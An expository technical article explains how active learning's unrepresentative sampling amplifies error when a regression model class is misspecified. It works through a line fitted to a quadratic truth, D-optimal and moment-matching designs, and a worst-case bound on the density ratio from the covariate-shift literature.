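# How a misspecified model class amplifies the sampling bias of active learning

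## Active learning, covariate shift and misspecified model classes

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses the examples it learns from. In ordinary supervised learning, someone gathers a set of inputs, adds the correct output (the label) to each and trains a model on the pairs. An active learner starts with unlabelled inputs and, to save money and time, requests labels a few at a time, each time for the inputs that look most informative. Statisticians call much the same practice optimal experimental design. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) mentions rare medical conditions, texts that need human coders and the preferences of online users as cases where labels are scarce, expensive or slow to arrive.

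Suppose a town wants to estimate the market value of each of its 20,000 houses from its floor area. A public register lists the floor areas, but each label is a surveyor's valuation that costs a few hundred pounds, and the town can afford only 200. It can choose the houses by random sampling, which is the baseline for judging any active method. Or it can let an algorithm choose them, in the hope that 100 well-chosen valuations will give estimates as accurate as 200 random ones.

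The houses an algorithm picks will usually not be representative of the town. Whether this matters depends on the formula the town is fitting. If some choice of parameters makes the formula match the true relation between value and floor area, an unrepresentative sample loses at most some precision, which further valuations can restore. If no choice does, the selection of houses determines which wrong formula the town ends up with, and the extra error remains however many valuations the town pays for.

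### The active learning loop

Most active learners repeat the same few steps:

1. Fit a model to the labels available so far.
2. Give every candidate input a score, using a rule known as the acquisition function.
3. Buy the label of the input with the highest score.
4. Add the new pair to the training data, refit, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The acquisition function carries the idea of what "informative" means. Sloman and colleagues study expected information gain, the amount by which a new label should, on average, narrow the model's probability distribution over its own parameters. For linear regression with a fixed noise level, they show that ranking inputs by this score amounts to ranking them by predictive variance,

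$$\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the terms of the formula (for a straight line, 1 and $x$) and $S$ is the current covariance matrix of the coefficients, a record of how uncertain they still are. For a line, this variance grows with distance from the middle of the data. The algorithm therefore sends the surveyor to the smallest cottages and the largest villas, much as one steadies a ruler by holding its two ends.

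The update of $S$ uses the floor areas and the assumed noise but not the valuations. The algorithm would therefore choose the same houses whatever the surveyor reported, even if the valuations contradicted the line. For models that are not linear in their parameters, the labels do affect which points are chosen.

The score also does not account for how common an input is. In a town with only a dozen villas, for example, a villa can still be very informative about the slope of a line. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues criticise BALD, a common acquisition function that also measures information about parameters, on the same grounds in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. They argue that BALD ignores the input distribution and so tends to favour data that matter little for prediction.

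### Covariate shift and the density ratio

The target distribution, $p$, describes the inputs on which the trained model will be evaluated, here all 20,000 houses. The sampling distribution, $q$, describes the labelled inputs used to train it, and active learning makes $q$ differ from $p$.

Active selection does not change how the output depends on the input. The algorithm picks a house before anyone knows its valuation, and the surveyor values the house in the same way whatever the reason for the visit. At any given floor area, valuations therefore have the same distribution in the active sample as in the town. If the town had learned only from owners who came forward to report a high price, the labels would have influenced the selection and distorted the relation between floor area and valuation. Statisticians call an input a covariate, and covariate shift means that the inputs follow different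 distributions in training and in use while the distribution of the output at each input stays the same. When earlier labels steer later choices, the training points are no longer independent of one another, as Sloman and colleagues note, but each new label still comes from the same distribution given its input.

The density ratio measures the shift at each input:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose the smallest and largest houses make up a tenth of the town but receive half of the visits, and visits are spread evenly within each group. The ratio of a group's share of houses to its share of visits is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for those houses and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the rest. The largest value, $C$, is 1.8, which is mild. An algorithm that visited only the extremes would make the ratio infinite for almost every house.

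### Three sources of error

A model class, or hypothesis class, is the set of functions the learner can choose from, such as all straight lines $a + bx$. The best-in-class predictor is the member with the lowest expected error under the target distribution. A class is well-specified if it contains the true relationship and misspecified if it does not.

Authors differ on how much "the true relationship" includes. Sloman and colleagues include the whole distribution of outputs at each input, with its noise. Sugiyama and Kawanabe (2012), in the chapter *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, require only that the class contain the average output at each input, written $\mu(x)$ below. The second definition is enough for least squares, which estimates that average by picking the function with the smallest average squared error.

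For a linear class, the squared error of a fitted function $\hat f$ on new houses from the town splits into three parts. Writing $f_p$ for the best-in-class predictor,

$$E_p[(Y-\hat f)^2] = E_p[(Y-\mu)^2] + E_p[(\mu-f_p)^2] + E_p[(f_p-\hat f)^2].$$

The first part is label noise. Two houses of equal size can sell for different prices, and no function of floor area can predict the difference. The second part is misspecification error, the distance between the truth and the best line. It depends on the model class and the town, and no sampling plan changes it. The third part is estimation error, the distance between the best line and the line the learner has.

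Under random sampling, estimation error shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that this error has two sources. The more familiar is label noise, which moves the fitted coefficients. The other arises when the true relationship is curved. Even without noise, the fitted line then changes from sample to sample because the inputs fall in different places. This second component is what makes active learning risky. It shrinks to zero under random sampling, because a growing random sample increasingly resembles the population, but an actively chosen sample comes to resemble a different distribution, so the component settles at a nonzero value.

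Misspecification amplification is the part of the third term that remains with unlimited data. It is error beyond the misspecification error, and it arises because the sample was unrepresentative. Active learning bias is a broader term for any error that comes from treating actively chosen data as a random sample.

### Where least squares ends up

With unlimited data, least squares returns the member of the class $\mathcal F$ that lies closest to the truth on average over the sampling distribution:

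$$f_q = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F} E_{x\sim q}\big[(\mu(x)-f(x))^2\big].$$

In geometric terms, this is a projection of $\mu$ onto the class. If $\mu$ belongs to the class, the smallest possible average is zero, and $\mu$ attains it for every $q$. If $\mu$ lies outside the class, every member is too high or too low in some places, and $q$ determines how much the error in each place contributes to the average.

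For linear classes the answer has an explicit form, which Buja and colleagues take as their starting point. Let $x$ now stand for the vector of terms, including the constant 1. The coefficients that least squares approaches are

$$\beta(q) = E_q[xx^\top]^{-1}\,E_q[x\,\mu(x)].$$

Split the truth into the best-in-class predictor, with coefficients $b$, and whatever it misses, $r(x)$, so that $\mu(x) = x^\top b + r(x)$. Substitution gives

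$$\beta(q) = b + E_q[xx^\top]^{-1}\,E_q[x\,r(x)].$$

In a well-specified class, $r$ is zero everywhere, so the second term vanishes and every sampling distribution leads to $b$. In a misspecified class, the second term vanishes when $q = p$, by the definition of $b$, but generally not for other choices of $q$. Buja and colleagues state that, among distributions with the same $\mu$, the best line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if $\mu$ is nonlinear. For example, if the true function is $x^2$, the best line rises when the inputs are spread evenly over 0 to 1 and falls when they are spread evenly over −1 to 0 (Ding, 2024, *Linear Model and Extensions*).

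The formula requires $E_q[xx^\top]$ to be invertible, which means that the sample must identify the coefficients. For a line, two different floor areas are enough. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) keeps this condition and generalizes the rest by defining a fitted quantity as well-specified if it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. With only two floor areas, however, a line can pass exactly through the average response at each, so a sample taken entirely from the two ends of the range shows no misfit, however curved the true relationship is between them. An active learner that concentrates on the ends can therefore miss the evidence that its model class is misspecified.

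This also applies to losses other than squared error. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) gives the general reason using a condition called pointwise domination, which holds when a single member of the class has the lowest expected loss at every input. That member also has the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs, so it remains the best choice under any covariate shift. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed output, a class that contains the truth always has a dominating member. A class without the truth may have one too, as it does when it has only one member. Misspecification is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for the choice of sample to affect which model is learned in the limit of infinite data.

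The size of the misspecification also matters, and it depends on the range of inputs. Between 80 and 100 square metres, almost any smooth curve is close to a line. Wen and colleagues describe a case in which the best line stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth over the whole interval, and they conclude that reweighting the data would gain little there. That reassurance applies only to the best line. A learner whose labels all come from one short stretch of the interval can fit the local slope instead and extrapolate it far beyond that stretch.

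### What a correct class guarantees

For well-specified classes there is a strong positive result. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study maximum likelihood, the method that picks the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable; with normally distributed noise of constant size it coincides with least squares. They apply it to the shifted sample as it stands, with no correction. Under regularity conditions, and once the number of labels $n$ is large enough, its excess error on the target is, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, at most

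$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T\,I_S^{-1})}{n}.$$

Here $I_S$, the Fisher information of the sampling distribution, measures how precisely the sample determines the parameters, and $I_T$ measures how much an error in each parameter increases the loss on the target. Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can beat plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

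Their linear example shows how the shift increases the number of labels needed. If the sampled inputs follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, and the target has the same spread but a centre at distance $a$ from the sample's, the trace is $a^2 + d$. With $d = 5$, the trace rises from 5 without a shift to 30 when $a = 5$, so achieving the same bound takes six times as many labels, but the error still falls in proportion to $1/n$. The bound does not require a finite density ratio. If value really were a linear function of floor area, the town could use cottages and villas alone to learn the price of every house in between.

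The theorem covers independent draws from a fixed sampling distribution, so it does not apply to a learner that chooses inputs based on earlier labels. This gap is harmless for the linear learner described above, because it chooses inputs without using the labels, and least squares with a correctly specified model is unbiased for any fixed set of inputs that identifies the coefficients.

### How the two problems came together

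MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) derived several information-based scores and remarked that all of them assume a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness". Econometricians had already used this dependence on a correct model class to detect misspecification. As Wen and colleagues recount, White showed in 1981 that the fit of a correct regression model converges to the same limit under any fixed weighting of the observations, and built tests for misspecification on the difference between weighted and unweighted fits.

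*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) provides the link to covariate shift. Shimodaira showed that when the model is misspecified and the sample is large, the best weight for each observation is the density ratio (the method now known as importance weighting), whereas when the model is correct, the observations are best left unweighted. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between the two. Shimodaira named the design of experiments as one setting where such shifts arise.

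Sloman and colleagues applied the argument to Bayesian adaptive design, in which experimenters choose each trial by expected information gain. They argue that two weaknesses of active learning that people tend to list separately, biased sampling and vulnerability to a wrong model, are closely related, because biased sampling can amplify the bias of the trained model when the model class is misspecified. They define active learning bias as the expected loss of the adaptively trained model minus that of the best-fitting member of the class, and they study it as the number of observations grows without limit.

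Researchers disagree about how often model classes are misspecified in practice. Ge and colleagues think the well-specified setting is increasingly relevant because very large models can closely approximate almost any true relationship. Sugiyama and Kawanabe expect practical models to be wrong to some degree, and exclude only very poor ones, such as a straight line fitted to a wildly oscillating function. The theorem of Ge and colleagues requires the class to contain the true relationship exactly, so it doesn't cover a class that narrowly misses it. They also prove that plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer when the class is misspecified. Very large models are also of little use to the psychologists and clinicians whom Sloman and colleagues have in mind, who often want a small model with parameters they can interpret. A larger class would defeat the purpose of their experiments.

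## Fitting a quadratic truth with a line and with a quadratic

### A published example in four panels

Sloman and colleagues introduce their paper with a four-panel figure that shows the effect of a wrong model class when there is one input and the true relationship is $\mu(x)=x^2$. In each panel, a red curve marks the true average output, and the labels scatter around it with normal noise. Blue dots are the training data, and grey shading shows the trained model's predictions, darker where the model gives an output a higher probability. The two upper panels use the class $bx^2$, which is well-specified because $b=1$ gives the truth. The two lower panels use $bx$, the class of straight lines through the origin, which is misspecified because no value of $b$ gives the truth. In the left-hand panels, the training inputs are a random sample from the target distribution, which is uniform along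 the horizontal axis. In the right-hand panels, they come from only part of the axis.

In the upper row, the model fitted on part of the axis still predicts well on the rest. In the lower row, the line fitted to the restricted sample generalizes much worse than the line fitted to the representative sample. Sloman and colleagues attribute this difference to how each formula extends beyond its data. Both formulas constrain the predictions equally where there are no dots, but only $bx^2$ constrains them correctly.

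This figure shows the effect of fitting a misspecified model class to a shifted sample. No algorithm chose the inputs, so the figure does not show which shift an active learner would cause.

### The same example in numbers

To put sizes on the effect, let the target distribution be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the restricted sample be uniform on the lower half, from 0 to 1/2. For the class $bx$, the general formula for the least-squares coefficients, $\beta(q)$, reduces to

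$$b(q)=\frac{E_q[x^3]}{E_q[x^2]}.$$

On the full interval the average of $x^k$ is $1/(k+1)$, so a representative sample gives $b=\frac{1/4}{1/3}=\frac34$. The error of this line on the target, leaving out label noise, is

$$\int_0^1\Big(x^2-\tfrac34x\Big)^2dx=\tfrac15-\tfrac38+\tfrac3{16}=\tfrac1{80}.$$

This is the misspecification error of the class.

On the lower half the averages of $x^3$ and $x^2$ are 1/32 and 1/12, so the restricted sample gives $b=\frac38$. The line is half as steep, and at $x=1$, where the truth is 1, it predicts 0.375. Its error on the target is

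$$\tfrac15-\tfrac3{16}+\tfrac3{64}=\tfrac{19}{320},$$

which is 4.75 times as large as 1/80. More labels from the lower half would not reduce it.

The restricted sample also makes the fit look better than it is. On the lower half alone, the line $\frac38x$ has an error of only 1/1280, because a short piece of a parabola is nearly straight. A learner that judged each of the two lines on its own training inputs would prefer the worse one, because its error on those inputs is sixteen times smaller.

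With the class $bx^2$, the same calculation gives $b(q)=E_q[x^4]/E_q[x^4]=1$ for any sample that includes inputs other than 0, so restricting the sample to the lower half reduces only precision. For labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the estimated $b$ is $\sigma^2/(n\,E_q[x^4])$, or $5\sigma^2/n$ for the full interval and $80\sigma^2/n$ for the lower half. The lower half therefore needs sixteen times as many labels to reach the same variance. The trace in the bound of Ge and colleagues is also 16 here.

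In both classes the predictive variance is largest at $x=1$, so an active learner that queries where the variance is largest puts every label there rather than in the lower half. This unrepresentative sample helps the correct class, $bx^2$, by reducing the variance of $b$ from $5\sigma^2/n$ to $\sigma^2/n$. It makes the wrong class, $bx$, less accurate because the labels at $x=1$ average 1, which makes the fit $y=x$ and raises the error from 1/80 to 1/30, a factor of about 2.7.

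### Where a straight-line learner takes its labels

Lines through the origin are an odd thing to fit, so give the learner an intercept as well and let it choose from $a+bx$. Suppose it has $n$ labels, at inputs with mean $\bar x$ and average squared distance $s^2$ from that mean. The variance of its prediction at a new input is

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{s^2}\right].$$

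The 1 in the brackets comes from uncertainty about the height of the line at the centre of the data, $\bar x$. The other term comes from uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the centre. The variance is therefore always largest at the end of the interval farther from $\bar x$.

Suppose a learner starts with labels at 0.2 and 0.4. Their mean position is 0.3, which is farther from 1 than from 0, so the learner places the third label at 1. That moves the mean to 0.53, so the fourth label goes at 0. The mean then drops to 0.40, the fifth label goes at 1, and the learner alternates between the ends from then on.

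Other starting points lead to the same pattern. Let $D$ be the sum of $x_i-\frac12$ over all the labelled inputs. When $D$ is negative, the mean is below 1/2, so the next label goes to 1 and $D$ rises by 1/2. When $D$ is positive, the next label goes to 0 and $D$ falls by 1/2. So $D$ moves towards zero and then stays between −1/2 and 1/2. The mean is $\frac12+D/n$, so it approaches 1/2 as the number of labels $n$ grows. Since all new labels are at 0 or 1, half of them end up at each.

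This arrangement is the D-optimal design for a straight line. A design is a list of inputs with the share of the labels that each receives. For a class with terms $\phi(x)$, the information matrix of a design $q$ is $M=E_q[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top]$, and the fitted coefficients have covariance matrix $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}M^{-1}$. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of $M$, and so minimizes the volume of the region in which the coefficients plausibly lie. For a line, the determinant is $E_q[x^2]-E_q[x]^2$, which is the variance of the inputs. On the interval from 0 to 1, that variance is at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only with half the labels at each end.

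Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that D-optimal designs also minimize the largest predictive variance anywhere on the range. The predictive variance of a class with $k$ coefficients, averaged over a design's own inputs, is always $k\sigma^2/n$, so the largest value cannot be smaller. A design is D-optimal exactly when the largest value equals $k\sigma^2/n$. The endpoint design is D-optimal because its predictive variance is $2\sigma^2/n$ at both ends and less in between. Wynn (1970), in *The Sequential Generation of D-Optimum Experimental Designs*, showed that adding one point at a time, always where the predictive variance is highest, converges to a D-optimal design. The active learner follows this rule, and Sloman and colleagues cite Wynn's result to connect their information-seeking learner with the older theory.

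### What the two ends teach a line

At 0 the labels average 0, and at 1 they average 1. With unlimited labels the fit is therefore the line $y=x$, with an error of

$$\int_0^1(x-x^2)^2dx=\tfrac13-\tfrac12+\tfrac15=\tfrac1{30}.$$

The best line has slope $\mathrm{Cov}(x,x^2)/\mathrm{Var}(x)=\frac{1/12}{1/12}=1$ under the target distribution, and it passes through the point of averages (1/2, 1/3). So it is $y=x-\frac16$, and its error is

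$$\mathrm{Var}(x^2)-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,x^2)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}=\tfrac4{45}-\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac1{180}.$$

The active learner's error is six times as large. Its line has the right slope, but the intercept is too high by 1/6, which adds $(1/6)^2=1/36$ to the unavoidable 1/180. If house values rose with floor area along a similar curve, a line fitted to only the smallest and largest houses would overvalue every house in between.

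For any quadratic truth and a uniform target on any interval, the endpoint design leaves six times the error of the best line. Adding a constant or a multiple of $x$ to the truth changes neither error, because the line absorbs the added term. Stretching the interval changes both errors in the same proportion.

Truths of other shapes can cause larger errors. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) considers all misfits of a given average size and calculates the error from the worst one. In one example, a straight line is fitted on 40 evenly spaced inputs. Under a uniform design, the error from misfit never exceeds that of the best line. With half the labels at each end, it can be twenty times that of the best line. The worst truth stays close to the best line at the 38 inner points and jumps away from it, in the same direction, at the two ends. With $N$ inputs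 the factor is $N/2$, so it grows without limit as the grid gets finer. The endpoint design does reduce the average variance by about a third. Wiens observes that variance-optimal designs generally use as few distinct points as possible, which is why they perform poorly when the model is wrong.

### Giving the learner the right class

A learner with the class $a+bx+cx^2$ behaves the same way but takes its labels in three places. *Approximate Optimal Designs for Multivariate Polynomial Regression* (2017) gives the known solution for polynomials of any degree $d$ on the interval from −1 to 1. The D-optimal design divides the labels equally among $d+1$ points, the roots of $(1-t^2)P_d'(t)$, where $P_d'$ is the derivative of the Legendre polynomial of degree $d$. These are the two ends of the interval for $d=1$, and the ends and the middle for $d=2$. On the interval from 0 to 1, the design for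 $d=2$ therefore puts a third of the labels at each of 0, 1/2 and 1.

There the labels average 0, 1/4 and 1. The only quadratic through those three points is $x^2$, so the learner recovers the truth even though its sample is very different from the target distribution.

It also does so more cheaply than random sampling. With $t=2x-1$, the variance of its prediction is

$$\frac{3\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1-\tfrac32t^2(1-t^2)\Big].$$

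The average of $t^2(1-t^2)$ over the target is $\frac13-\frac15=\frac2{15}$, so the average variance is $\frac{3\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac45=2.4\,\sigma^2/n$. Under random sampling it is about $3\sigma^2/n$, one $\sigma^2/n$ for each coefficient, once the sample is large enough to resemble the target. Active sampling therefore needs about a fifth fewer labels for the same average variance. Judged on variance alone, which is the learner's own criterion, the saving looks larger for the line, even though the line is the wrong class. The average of $1+4(x-\frac12)^2$ is 4/3, so the endpoint design has an average variance of $\frac43\sigma^2/n$ against about $2\sigma^2/n$ for random sampling, a saving of about a third.

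### Two labels' places that give the best line

The endpoint design fails because the parabola and the best line are far apart at the ends. But they do meet. Setting $x^2=x-\frac16$ gives

$$x=\tfrac12\pm\tfrac1{2\sqrt3},$$

or about 0.211 and 0.789. If half the labels go to each of these inputs, the fitted line passes through two points of the parabola that also lie on the best line, so it is the best line. The amplification is zero.

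This sample is as unrepresentative as the endpoint sample, since each covers only two inputs out of a continuum and the density ratio is infinite almost everywhere. A bound based on the density ratio has to allow for the worst possible truth, so it is the same for both designs. But for a quadratic truth, the endpoint sample leaves six times the minimum error, while this sample leaves exactly the minimum.

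The least-squares fit of $a+bx$ to $x^2$ depends only on the sample averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, so any sample with the same three averages as the target gives the same line. For the uniform target, these averages, or moments, are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Labels at $\frac12\pm\frac1{2\sqrt3}$ reproduce all three. For the endpoint design, all three moments are 1/2, so only the first matches the target.

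*A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (Box and Draper, 1959) gives the general rule for fitting a polynomial of degree $d_1$ over a region when the truth is a polynomial of higher degree $d_2$. It proves that the average squared bias is smallest, whatever the coefficients of the neglected terms, when the design's moments match those of a uniform distribution over the region up to order $d_1+d_2$. For a line fitted to a parabola, that means up to order three. On the interval from −1 to 1, which the paper uses, matching requires a root mean square distance from the centre of $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58. On an interval half as long, this becomes the $1/(2\sqrt3)$ above.

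Labels at three inputs can also match the moments, with a sixth of them at 0, two-thirds at 1/2 and a sixth at 1. These are the weights of Simpson's rule, which integrates cubics exactly. The quadratic learner's three inputs therefore work for fitting a line if the labels are split this way. Equal shares instead produce $y=x-\frac1{12}$, which has an error of 1/80. Among designs that match the moments, Box and Draper preferred those that also make curvature easy to detect. That favours the three-input design, since labels at only two inputs cannot reveal a misfit.

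The guarantee depends on knowing the degree of the truth. If the truth is $x^3$, the fourth moment matters too, and it is 7/36 for the two-point design but 1/5 for the target. The fitted slope is then 5/6 instead of the best slope, 9/10. This line has only about 3% more error than the best line, while the endpoint design has almost six times the best line's error. If nothing is known about the degree, Box and Draper's rule leads to an even spread over the region. They thought such complete ignorance unrealistic, because most real response curves are smooth.

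### When the endpoints are still worth it

With finite data there is noise to consider as well, and the endpoint design is the better one at averaging it out. Every design that is symmetric about 1/2 gives the correct slope on average, so its bias comes only from the height of the line. If $s^2$ is again the variance of the labelled inputs, the expected error on the target is

$$\frac1{180}+\Big(s^2-\frac1{12}\Big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac1{12s^2}\Big).$$

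The middle term is the amplification, which vanishes when the sample is as spread out as the target. The last term is the variance, which always improves with more spread. The endpoint design has $s^2=1/4$ and an error of $\frac1{30}+\frac43\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$. The moment-matching design has $s^2=1/12$ and an error of $\frac1{180}+2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$. The endpoints win as long as

$$\frac1{36}<\frac23\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n<24\sigma^2.$$

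When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole rise of the curve, labeling the endpoints does better for the first 24 labels. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it does better only for the first six. Below about 0.29, it does worse even with two labels, the fewest that can determine a line.

The following errors are for $\sigma=1$. The last column is for the learner with the correct quadratic class.

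| Labels | Line, labels at 0 and 1 | Line, labels at 0.211 and 0.789 | Quadratic, labels at 0, 1/2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.200 |
| 24 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.100 |
| 48 | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 96 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 960 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.0025 |
| Unlimited | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0 |

With only 12 very noisy labels, the straight line fitted to actively chosen labels does best of the three, because it has only two coefficients to estimate and the most favourable inputs for estimating them. The moment-matched line does best from 24 to 72 labels, and the quadratic does best after that. A pilot study that stopped at 12 labels could correctly conclude that active learning with a straight line had worked well, but scaling the method up to 960 labels would give more than four times the error of the moment-matched line.

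Random sampling has slightly higher error than the moment-matching design because it matches the moments only approximately. *Minimax robust active learning for approximately specified regression models* (Nie, Wiens and Zhai, 2018) counts the resulting variation from sample to sample as a separate part of the error, alongside label noise and bias. Here it adds about $1/(70n)$, which is small compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ unless the labels are nearly noiseless. Random sampling therefore needs a few more labels than the matched design to beat the endpoints, but it does so for the same reason.

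A learner can also use a spread $s$ between those of the matched design (0.29) and the endpoints (0.5). Minimizing the error formula over $s^2$ shows that sampling at the ends of the interval is the best symmetric design only up to $n=4\sigma^2$. At $n=24\sigma^2$, where the matched and endpoint designs have equal error, a design with $s\approx0.39$ has about 16% less error than either.

Box and Draper examined the same compromise and found that it usually lies close to the matched design. On their scale, ignoring noise gives a spread of 0.58, and ignoring bias gives the widest design possible. The best spread is 0.62 when noise and bias contribute equally to the error, and only 0.72 when noise contributes four times as much. They concluded that an experimenter who must ignore one of the two would probably do better to ignore the noise. The numbers here support this over a wide range. The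 matched design has a lower error than the endpoints until $n$ falls to $24\sigma^2$, where noise contributes fifteen times as much as bias to the matched design's error. With fewer labels, it is better to ignore the bias. Box and Draper's advice depends on their guess that people typically choose a region and a polynomial that make the two kinds of error roughly equal, which they admitted was imprecise.

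Early work on active learning for regression took the opposite approach to Box and Draper's. As Nie and colleagues recount, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan assumed in 1996 that the squared bias was negligible, chose inputs to minimize variance, and called actively reducing bias the most important remaining problem. Others assumed that the misfit would shrink as the sample grew. Nie and colleagues find such assumptions "somewhat artificial", and this example shows why. The misfit of a line to a parabola is fixed, so it becomes a larger share of the remaining error with each additional label.

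### Stronger curves, and a ratio that includes noise

A more strongly curved truth, $cx^2$, makes the class of lines more misspecified. Multiplying every label by $c$ multiplies every least-squares coefficient by $c$, so the endpoint design now leads to $y=cx$, with error $c^2/30$, and the best line is $y=cx-\frac c6$, with error $c^2/180$. Both errors and the gap between them grow with the square of the curvature, but the ratio of the errors stays at six. The break-even point moves to $n=24\sigma^2/c^2$, so doubling the curvature quarters the number of labels below which the endpoint design has the lower expected error.

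Sloman and colleagues nevertheless report that a ratio of this kind rises with misspecification. In their measurements, active learning bias is the expected loss of the adaptively trained model divided by that of the best-fitting one, minus 1. In a workshop version of the paper, Sloman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between this quantity and the degree of misspecification when they fitted lines to quadratic truths. The two results are compatible, because their losses include label noise. In terms of squared error, with the noise included, the ratio for the endpoint design is

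$$\frac{\sigma^2+c^2/30}{\sigma^2+c^2/180}=1+\frac{5c^2}{c^2+180\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, this ratio is 1.03 for $c=1$, 2.8 for $c=10$ and 5.9 for $c=100$. When the curve is weak, noise makes up most of both lines' losses, which keeps the ratio near one. As the curve strengthens, the ratio climbs towards six. Sloman and colleagues measure loss by the negative log-likelihood. For normal noise with fixed variance, this is a constant plus squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, so their ratio should follow the same pattern.

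Their linear learner also samples the same inputs whatever the truth, so with enough labels its noise-free ratio would be constant, however strongly the truth curved. The correlation of 0.95 is evidence that the extra loss grows relative to a fixed amount of noise. That growth is real and matters to anyone who uses the predictions, but it does not mean that active sampling multiplies the misspecification error by a larger factor when the model is more wrong. When a line is fitted to a parabola, that factor depends on where the labels are, not on how strongly the parabola bends.

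## The worst case: two predictors with equal training error

With labels only at the two ends of the interval, a line fitted to a parabola has six times the smallest possible error, and for other true functions the factor can be larger. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the model class is arbitrary and the learner has no information about the target distribution, the worst-case factor for least squares is the largest density ratio, $C$. If the class contains a predictor within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, least squares can have a squared error close to $C\varepsilon^2$, even with unlimited data.

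### The bound for least squares

The theorem requires a predictor $\bar f$ in the class with $|\bar f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\varepsilon$ at every input $x$. This is stronger than requiring a small average error, and it ensures that the squared error of $\bar f$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$ under any target distribution. Amortila and colleagues also assume that the labelled inputs are independent draws from a sampling distribution $q$ and that $C$ is finite. To keep the proofs simple, they take a class with a finite number of members, $|\mathcal F|$, and assume that all labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1.

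With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared error of least squares on the target, leaving out label noise, is then at most

$$C\left(3\varepsilon^2+\frac{56\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{3n}\right).$$

The proof has two steps. The first bounds the error on the sampling distribution, where $\bar f$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$. Least squares returns a predictor that fits the labels at least as well, so its error there can't be much larger, and the bracket bounds it. The 3 allows for chance in a finite sample; with unlimited data the bracket is just $\varepsilon^2$. The second step moves to the target distribution, where each input counts at most $C$ times as much as it did in training, so the average error grows by at most a factor of $C$.

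Adding labels shrinks the statistical term toward zero. The shift slows this by dividing the effective number of labels by $C$, so with $C=16$, 1,600 labels are as useful as 100 without the shift. If the class is well specified, $\varepsilon=0$ and this slowdown is the worst effect of the shift. The misspecification term, $C\varepsilon^2$, doesn't depend on $n$, so more labels don't reduce it. This term is the more surprising of the two because the class contains a predictor whose error never exceeds $\varepsilon^2$, but least squares may not choose it.

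### Two predictors and a tie

Amortila and colleagues use a class with only two members to prove that least squares may not find it. When $C=16$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but all the target inputs lie between 0 and 1/16. Every label is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so the true average label is 0.5 at every input.

The flat predictor predicts 0.6 at every input, so it is off by 0.1 everywhere. The stepped predictor predicts 0.9 on the strip and 0.5 elsewhere, so it is off by 0.4 on the strip and correct on the rest.

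| Predictor | Squared error on the strip | Squared error elsewhere | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stepped | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16/16 = 0.01 | 0.16 |

The two training errors are equal, so lowering the stepped predictor on the strip from 0.9 to 0.899 breaks the tie. Its training error falls to $0.399^2/16\approx0.00995$, and least squares with unlimited data selects it, with a test error of 0.159. Smaller reductions bring the test error arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2=0.16$. The same construction works for other values of $C$ and $\varepsilon$ as long as $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon\le\frac12$, with the bad predictor off by slightly less than $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ on a strip that holds $1/C$ of the training data.

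Only the worst case requires nearly equal training errors. A stepped predictor that is off by between 0.1 and 0.4 on the strip has lower training error than the flat one but higher test error. If it is off by 0.35, its training error is about 0.0077 and its test error about 0.12. With 100 labels, the coin flips are noisy enough that least squares picks the stepped predictor a little under 60% of the time. With 10,000 labels, it does so about 98% of the time. The expected test error therefore rises with more data, from about 0.075 to 0.12.

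Ge and colleagues had already shown that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer under covariate shift, but Amortila and colleagues point out that no member of the class in that example is uniformly close to the truth. The two-predictor example shows that least squares can fail even when the class has such a member.

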